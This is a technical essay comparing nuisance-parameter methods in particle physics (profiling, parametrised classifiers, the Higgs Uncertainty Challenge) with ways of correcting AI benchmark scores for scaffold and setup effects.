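The case for a pivot is weaker in evaluation than in physics, because an evaluator usually knows her setup, whereas a physicist never learns her detector's true energy scale. The evaluator chose the setup and can choose a different one for the next run. A pivotal score is computed from a run's item results, so the best estimate of ability from the item results and the setup together can't be less accurate than the best estimate from the pivotal score. In the earlier example with two blocks of items, subtracting a known setup effect left a typical error of 1.9 points, compared with 6.0 for the fully pivotal score.

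However, an evaluator who knows which setup she used still doesn't know how much it raised or lowered the score. Physicists have the opposite problem, because they can simulate what any energy scale would do to the data but don't know the actual scale. In both cases, the alternative to a pivot is to keep the unknown quantity in the statistical model and estimate it.

### Profiling

Physicists usually do this by *profiling*, the refitting of the nuisance parameter for each candidate $\mu$ that produces the profile likelihood ratio. Suppose an experiment expects $50\mu$ Higgs events and $100\nu$ background events, where $\mu$ is again the signal strength and $\nu$ corrects the predicted background. Earlier measurements put $\nu$ at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The experiment records 160 events. If the errors are roughly normal, the misfit of a pair of values is

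$$\frac{(160 - 50\mu - 100\nu)^2}{160} + \left(\frac{\nu - 1}{0.1}\right)^2.$$

The best fit is $\mu = 1.2$ and $\nu = 1$, with a misfit of zero. If the physicist tries $\mu = 2$ and leaves $\nu$ at 1, the misfit is 10. Profiling lets the background shrink to $\nu = 0.85$, which lowers the misfit to 6.2. The 68% interval contains every $\mu$ whose misfit after profiling is at most 1. It runs from 0.88 to 1.52. Ignoring the uncertainty in the background would narrow it to 0.95 to 1.45.

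More data can narrow the interval again. Suppose the physicist also counts events in a *control region*, where Higgs events are rare and she expects $400\nu$ background events. If she finds 400, then $\nu$ can't be far from 1, and the interval for $\mu$ shrinks to 0.93 to 1.47.

For a benchmark, other models' runs can serve as the control region. Say an evaluator has a new model's score in scaffold 2 and wants to know what it would have scored in scaffold 1. She runs $k$ reference models in both scaffolds and subtracts the average difference. If the differences vary between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average has an error of $5/\sqrt{k}$, and the new model's own difference departs from the average by another 5 points or so. The total error is

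$$5\sqrt{1 + 1/k},$$

which is 5.8 points with three reference models, 5.2 with ten, and never less than 5. A few reference models are enough to estimate the scaffold's average effect. The remaining error is mostly model-setup interaction, which only a run of the new model in scaffold 1 can reveal.

### A classifier that takes the nuisance parameter as an input

Profiling normally starts from a classifier that the analyst has already trained, and accounts for the nuisance parameter only afterwards. Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson (2021), in *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics*, brought the parameter into the classifier itself. They trained a network on simulated events at many values of the nuisance parameter $z$ and gave it each event's $z$ as an extra input. With ideal training, the output of this *parametrised classifier* is

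$$s(x, z) = \frac{p(x \mid z, \text{signal})}{p(x \mid z, \text{signal}) + p(x \mid z, \text{background})},$$

which is the best classifier for each value of $z$. The true $z$ of the real data is unknown, but the analyst doesn't need it. For each candidate $z$, she recomputes the scores of all the real events, sorts them into a histogram and compares it with the histogram that the simulator predicts for that $z$. She then profiles over $z$ as before.

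Ghosh and colleagues first tested this on two clouds of points in a plane. The signal cloud is centred at $(\cos z, \sin z)$ and the background cloud opposite it, at $(-\cos z, -\sin z)$. Changing $z$ rotates both clouds about the origin. The best classifier measures how far a point lies along the line between the two centres, so it has to rotate with them.

An exactly invariant classifier cannot separate signal from background here. Half a turn moves the signal cloud to where the background cloud was, so a score with the same signal distribution at every angle must have that distribution for background too. This holds even though the experiment used only a quarter of the circle, because for normal clouds, a score distribution that is exactly constant over any range of angles is constant over the whole circle.

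Separation here is the chance that a random signal point scores higher than a random background point. An ordinary classifier trained at 45 degrees reached 0.978 on data at that angle and 0.924 on data at 90 degrees. The parametrised classifier, given the correct angle, reached 0.978 on both. It also helped to determine the angle. With data at 90 degrees, the ordinary classifier's scores made 0 and 90 degrees equally likely, because the two angles are symmetric about its training angle, while the parametrised classifier's scores could rule out the small angles.

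The adversarial classifier, trained with the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce performance, measured the signal strength somewhat less precisely than the parametrised classifier at 45 degrees and much less precisely at 90. None of the settings tested worked well at both angles.

The more realistic test used simulated Higgs decays to tau particles, with the tau energy scale as the nuisance parameter. At the standard scale of 1, the ordinary and parametrised classifiers both gave ideal precision, while the adversarial classifier and one trained on pooled data from 24 energy scales were slightly less precise. At scales of 0.8 and 1.1, the ordinary classifier lost precision, but the parametrised one remained as precise as a classifier trained specifically for each scale.

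The comparison may overstate the parametrised classifier's advantage. In the two-cloud example, Ghosh and colleagues tuned little about the adversary besides $\lambda$, although adversarial training is sensitive to many settings. Their shifts of 10% and 20% are also far larger than the 1% uncertainty that the later Higgs contest assumed for the same energy scale, and a fixed classifier loses less when shifts are small. But the rotating-cloud example doesn't depend on tuning, since no adversary could make exact invariance useful there.

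A parametrised benchmark score would take the item results and the name of the setup as inputs, and could weight the items differently in each setup, whereas a pivot has to use the same weights in every setup. For example, if a tight token budget makes long problems almost impossible, the parametrised score could rely on short problems for runs with that budget and on both short and long problems for other runs.

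### Where invariance still helps

Ghosh and colleagues accept invariance in some cases. Removing the dependence on a nuisance parameter makes an analysis simpler, because the analyst no longer has to model that parameter. It can also improve the result when the analyst only counts the events that pass a selection, without fitting the nuisance parameter. A selection that removes more background can still make the signal less significant if it leaves the background too uncertain, as in the search for W-jets. The analyst may then get a better result by leaving out the feature behind that selection, which is the simplest form of invariance.

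They also warn that, with two simulators, removing a dependence can hide an uncertainty instead of reducing it. Ghosh and Nachman later tested this.

A benchmark resembles the counting experiment when people compare its score with a fixed pass mark. If a company considers only models that score above 60, nobody applying that rule will fit a statistical model of the scaffolds, so an 8-point scaffold effect can change which models pass. But the evaluator could correct the scores before publishing them, so this case needs a pivot only if she can't estimate the effect.

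### The Higgs Uncertainty Challenge

Benato, Bhimji and colleagues describe a contest that let physicists compare such methods on the same data. For each simulated experiment, entrants had to report an interval for the signal strength $\mu$ that would contain the true value 68.27% of the time. The organisers provided a program that could distort the data with any values of six nuisance parameters, but entrants didn't know the values behind the test data.

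Three of the parameters distort the measurements: the energy scale of the taus, the energy scale of the particle jets, and noise in a collision's apparent missing momentum. The others change the amount of background, with standard deviations of 0.1% for the total, 2% for events with pairs of top quarks, and 25% for events with two W or Z bosons.

The scoring rewarded narrow intervals, but only if they were honest. If $w$ is the average width of the intervals and $c$ is the share that contain the true value, the score is

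$$-\ln\bigl[(w + 0.01)\,f(c)\bigr].$$

The penalty $f(c)$ is 1 when $c$ is within two standard errors of 68.27%. Outside that range it grows quickly, and faster for intervals that are too narrow. With 100 simulated experiments, intervals that cover the truth 50% of the time score as if they were about 15 times as wide, compared with 8 times for intervals that cover it 86.5% of the time, which is equally far from the target.

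Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues (2025) report in *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* that two entries shared first place. The final round used 100 simulated experiments for each of 1,000 values of $\mu$. The two best scores were so close that resampling the results could not establish which was higher.

One of the winners was a team from Vienna. Benato, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Unbinned inclusive cross-section measurements with machine-learned systematic uncertainties*, describe how the team learned the effect of the nuisance parameters and then profiled all six. A background factor only rescales the number of events, so a formula is enough for it. For the other three parameters, the team trained networks to estimate how much more or less likely a given event $x$ becomes when the parameters shift:

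$$\frac{p(x \mid \nu)}{p(x \mid 0)} \approx \exp\Bigl(\sum_A \nu_A \Delta_A(x)\Bigr).$$

The nine $\nu_A$ are the three parameters, their squares and their products, and the network supplies the corresponding $\Delta_A(x)$ for each event. In simulated data with a true $\mu$ of 1, the resulting interval was ±0.17, compared with ±0.21 for a conventional fit to histograms. Much of the gain came from constraining the nuisance parameters more tightly. The jet energy scale contributed 11.5% uncertainty to $\mu$ in the conventional fit and 4% in the new one.

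This precision depends on an accurate model. When Benato, Giordano and colleagues left out a step that corrects the classifier's estimated probabilities, their estimate of $\mu$ was off by 0.3 to 0.4, about twice the stated uncertainty of 0.17.

*Contrastive Normalizing Flows for Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Estimation* (Elsharkawy and Kahn, 2025) describes the other winning entry, in which Ibrahim Elsharkawy combined robustness with modelling. He first trained networks on undistorted data to recognise events that are typical of the signal and unlike the background, or the reverse. Their outputs change relatively little when the nuisance parameters change. He then trained a classifier on these outputs and the original measurements, using data with 1,000 different settings of the nuisance parameters. Finally, he fitted $\mu$ together with the two energy scales, which affected the scores most.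 To set the width of the intervals, he simulated many experiments with random values of all six parameters and measured the spread of the $\mu$ estimates.

In a smaller test with 1,000 simulated experiments, this method produced intervals that averaged 0.44 in width and contained the true value 67% of the time. Training a classifier on distorted data and then fitting only $\mu$ produced intervals three times as wide, which contained the true value only 43% of the time. The methods differ in more than the fit, but the result suggests that training on varied data does not remove the need to handle the nuisance parameters afterwards.

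| Entry | Treatment of the nuisance parameters | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Benato, Giordano and colleagues | Learns the effect of all six and profiles them | −0.58 |
| Elsharkawy | Uses features that are fairly stable, fits two parameters, simulates all six | −0.58 |
| Hashizume (third) | Predicts the parameters from averages of the measurements and uses the predictions as inputs | −2.16 |

None of the three finalists describes using an adversary, although Benato, Bhimji and colleagues name one as a possible approach. All three estimated at least some of the nuisance parameters. Only the finalists published their methods, and a losing entry may have used an adversary, so the finalists' choices don't show that adversaries did worse.

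A later method comes closer to testing invariance on the same data. In *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties*, He, Krause and Wang (2026) trained a network without giving it the nuisance values as inputs. They sampled 100 settings in each pass through the data and averaged the loss over them, so that the output would change little between settings. They then profiled the nuisance parameters in a fit to histograms. Their intervals had an average width of 0.63 and contained the true value 67% of the time. The two winners' intervals were narrower, at 0.46 and 0.50, with almost the same coverage.

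Averaging over the settings makes the network's response more conservative, so He, Krause and Wang expected wider intervals. Krause and Wang had also worked on the Vienna entry, so they knew the alternative well. But the test conditions differed slightly, and some of the gap to the Vienna entry probably comes from sorting events into histograms.

The contest's design also favours modelling. Benato, Bhimji and colleagues point out that it covers only "known unknowns", because the organisers' program describes every distortion exactly. More generally, Elsharkawy and Kahn note that methods that enforce invariance often lose some power to separate signal from background, while methods that take the nuisance parameters as inputs depend on an accurate description of those parameters. In their view, no single approach has consistently performed best. No program can turn one scaffold's results into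 another's, so an evaluator who wants to model scaffolds has to learn their effects from runs.

### Choosing one setup

The easiest way to handle the setup is to use the same one for every model. This makes the scores comparable, but the choice of setup can determine the ranking. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six small language models that differ only in their training text. It ranks them under two setups, both using the same collection of Norwegian tasks with five worked examples in each prompt. One setup scored the full text of each answer and counted correct choices. The other listed the options with letters and measured the probability of the right one. The setups also averaged the tasks differently. The training text that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation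 of −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models swapped order.

A developer would use such a comparison to decide what to train a larger model on. Since nobody knows the right ranking, Qian and colleagues judged setups by three properties of the scores that a model produces during its training:

- The scores should rise as the model trains on more text.
- The best model should end up far above the score for random guessing, relative to the noise.
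- The ranking of the models should stay similar from one checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to the next.

They compared eight kinds of setup choice with 26 models of two billion parameters and 80 tasks in four languages. When two setups differed in only one choice, they counted which setup did better on each property. Prompts with five worked examples beat prompts with none in 70% of comparisons, and using several prompts beat using one. Other preferences changed with the size of the model:

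| Choice | Wins with small models | Wins with larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 93% | 63% |
| Share of correct choices | 6% | 37% |
| Scoring the full answer text, options not listed | 76% | 61% |
| Scoring a letter, options listed | 20% | 38% |

The larger group has only three models, with seven to nine billion parameters, so the second column is a rough guide. The direction of the difference makes sense, because small models have not yet learned to answer with a letter. The difference also means that an evaluator can't use one setup for models of every size.

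The method can identify setups that produce mostly noise, but not which setup measures the right thing. Qian and colleagues note that a setup could do well on all three properties while testing only a narrow skill. The study also covers models fresh from pretraining, not agents. An agent scaffold that solves the easy half of every task for the model might produce scores that are steady, rising and well above chance.

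### Five ways to report a score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two kinds of comparison between agents. Evaluators can use one disclosed scaffold for all models, or vary the scaffold systematically and report how much of the variation in scores comes from the models, the scaffolds and their interaction. An average, a range and a statistical correction are all ways to summarise results from varied setups, and a pivot would be another.

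Suppose an evaluator has 20 models and 10 setups. A full grid takes 200 runs. For a statistical correction, she could run every model in one reference setup and the same three models in each of the other nine setups, which takes 20 + 27 = 47 runs.

| Option | Runs at the start | Runs per new model | Other data needed | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed setup | 20 | 1 | None | How the models compare in that setup |
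| Average over setups | 200 | 10 | A weight for each setup | How well a model does across the listed setups |
| Reported range | 200 | 10 | None | How far the setup can move a model's score |
| Statistical correction | 47 | 1 | Models that ran in several setups | An estimated score in any listed setup, with an error margin |
| Pivot | 200 | 1 | A stand-in for true ability | A score that is comparable across the training setups |

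Reporting the range requires no extra runs once an evaluator has computed the average, and it helps readers see that a small lead may not hold in a different setup. But ranges grow with the number of setups. If a model's scores vary independently between setups with a standard deviation of 3 points, the typical range is 7 points over 5 setups and 13 or 14 points over 50. Two models' ranges are therefore comparable only if both models ran in the same setups. Ranges also don't show whether two models' scores rise and fall together. If model A scores 50 to 70 and model B scores 45 to 65, A might lead by 5 points in every setup or trail by 15 in some of them, so the evaluator should also publish the scores for each setup.

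A statistical correction is cheaper than an average because it predicts the missing cells of the grid. Bulut tested how well this works by hiding some public runs and predicting their scores from the fitted effects of the model and the scaffold. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| What the remaining runs included | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both the model and the scaffold | 7.4 | 4.1 |
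| Only one of them | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Neither | 11.7 | 19.6 |

In the first row for SWE-bench Verified, the prediction was for a model and scaffold that had never appeared together in the remaining runs. The 95% intervals in that row contained the run's ability 94% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 93% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the stated uncertainty was about right.

An error of 7.4 points is too large to rank the leading models, which often differ by less than 5. The correction was also hardly better than simply predicting that a model would match the average of its other runs, whatever the scaffold. That simpler method had an error of 7.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so knowing the scaffold improved the predictions by less than a point on one benchmark and not at all on the other. This fits Bulut's analysis, which attributes a small share of the variance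 to scaffolds when models and scaffolds are crossed.

The correction is more accurate than adding and subtracting averages in percentage points, which gave errors of 13.7 and 12.1 points. But it can't predict interactions. In simulated leaderboards, the error for new pairings was about 5 points when the interaction had a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and 14 to 15 points when it was 1 logit. Adding more tasks reduced the error only slightly.

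Bulut also describes a way to fill a full grid with fewer task attempts. After each task, an adaptive test picks the next one to match the agent's estimated ability. With 25 tasks instead of 500, it estimated a run's full score to within 3.2 points on average, compared with 7.0 points for the plain percentage on 25 random tasks. At 25 tasks per run, a grid of 200 runs needs 5,000 attempts, the same number as ten full runs. The evaluator first needs good estimates of the tasks' difficulty, and a scaffold that makes only certain tasks easier would distort the results. Still, the method makes it practical to measure an average over setups directly, without predicting the missing cells or training a pivot.

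A pivot is hard to justify for an evaluator who runs her own tests. It needs the same full grid as the average, plus training, and it gives readers less information, because they can't learn from a pivotal score how a model performs in the scaffold they plan to use. Its one advantage is that each new model needs only a single run, but a statistical correction also allows this and needs a smaller grid.

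### The cases left for a pivot

The best remaining case for removing the setup's effect is a score that somebody else published without disclosing the setup. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that such scores are not valid for comparing models, and that disclosure would fix this. Disclosure would take developers little effort, but readers can't force them to do it, and nobody can correct for a setup effect without knowing the setup.

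A pivot would help here only if the reader has the item results needed to compute a trained score, or if the developer publishes the trained score itself. The total percentage is not enough. A published score of 62 might come from a model that would score 62 in a neutral scaffold, or from one that would score 57 there but used a scaffold that adds 5 points, and no function of the number 62 can tell them apart.

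Another condition is that developers pick setups that raise their scores. As in the example with two blocks of items, a full pivot is not worth its loss of accuracy otherwise.

The public records of SWE-bench Verified partly meet these conditions. They contain the result of every run on every task, and teams choose their own scaffolds. Most runs are labelled with their scaffold but, as Bulut notes, runs with the same labels can differ in the scaffold's version and the number of attempts. An evaluator could vary both in her own grid, train a score to ignore them, and apply it to the published item results. This would not help with the 34 runs whose model is undisclosed.

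Modelling is possible even in this case. In a contest entry, Hashizume predicted the nuisance parameters from the data and used the predictions as inputs. A reader with item results could likewise estimate which setup produced them, for example from a sudden rise in failures on long tasks, and then correct for it. If the item results clearly identify the setup, this keeps information that a pivot would discard. A pivot is more useful when several setups fit the results equally well but imply different abilities, because a correction would then depend on guessing the setup.
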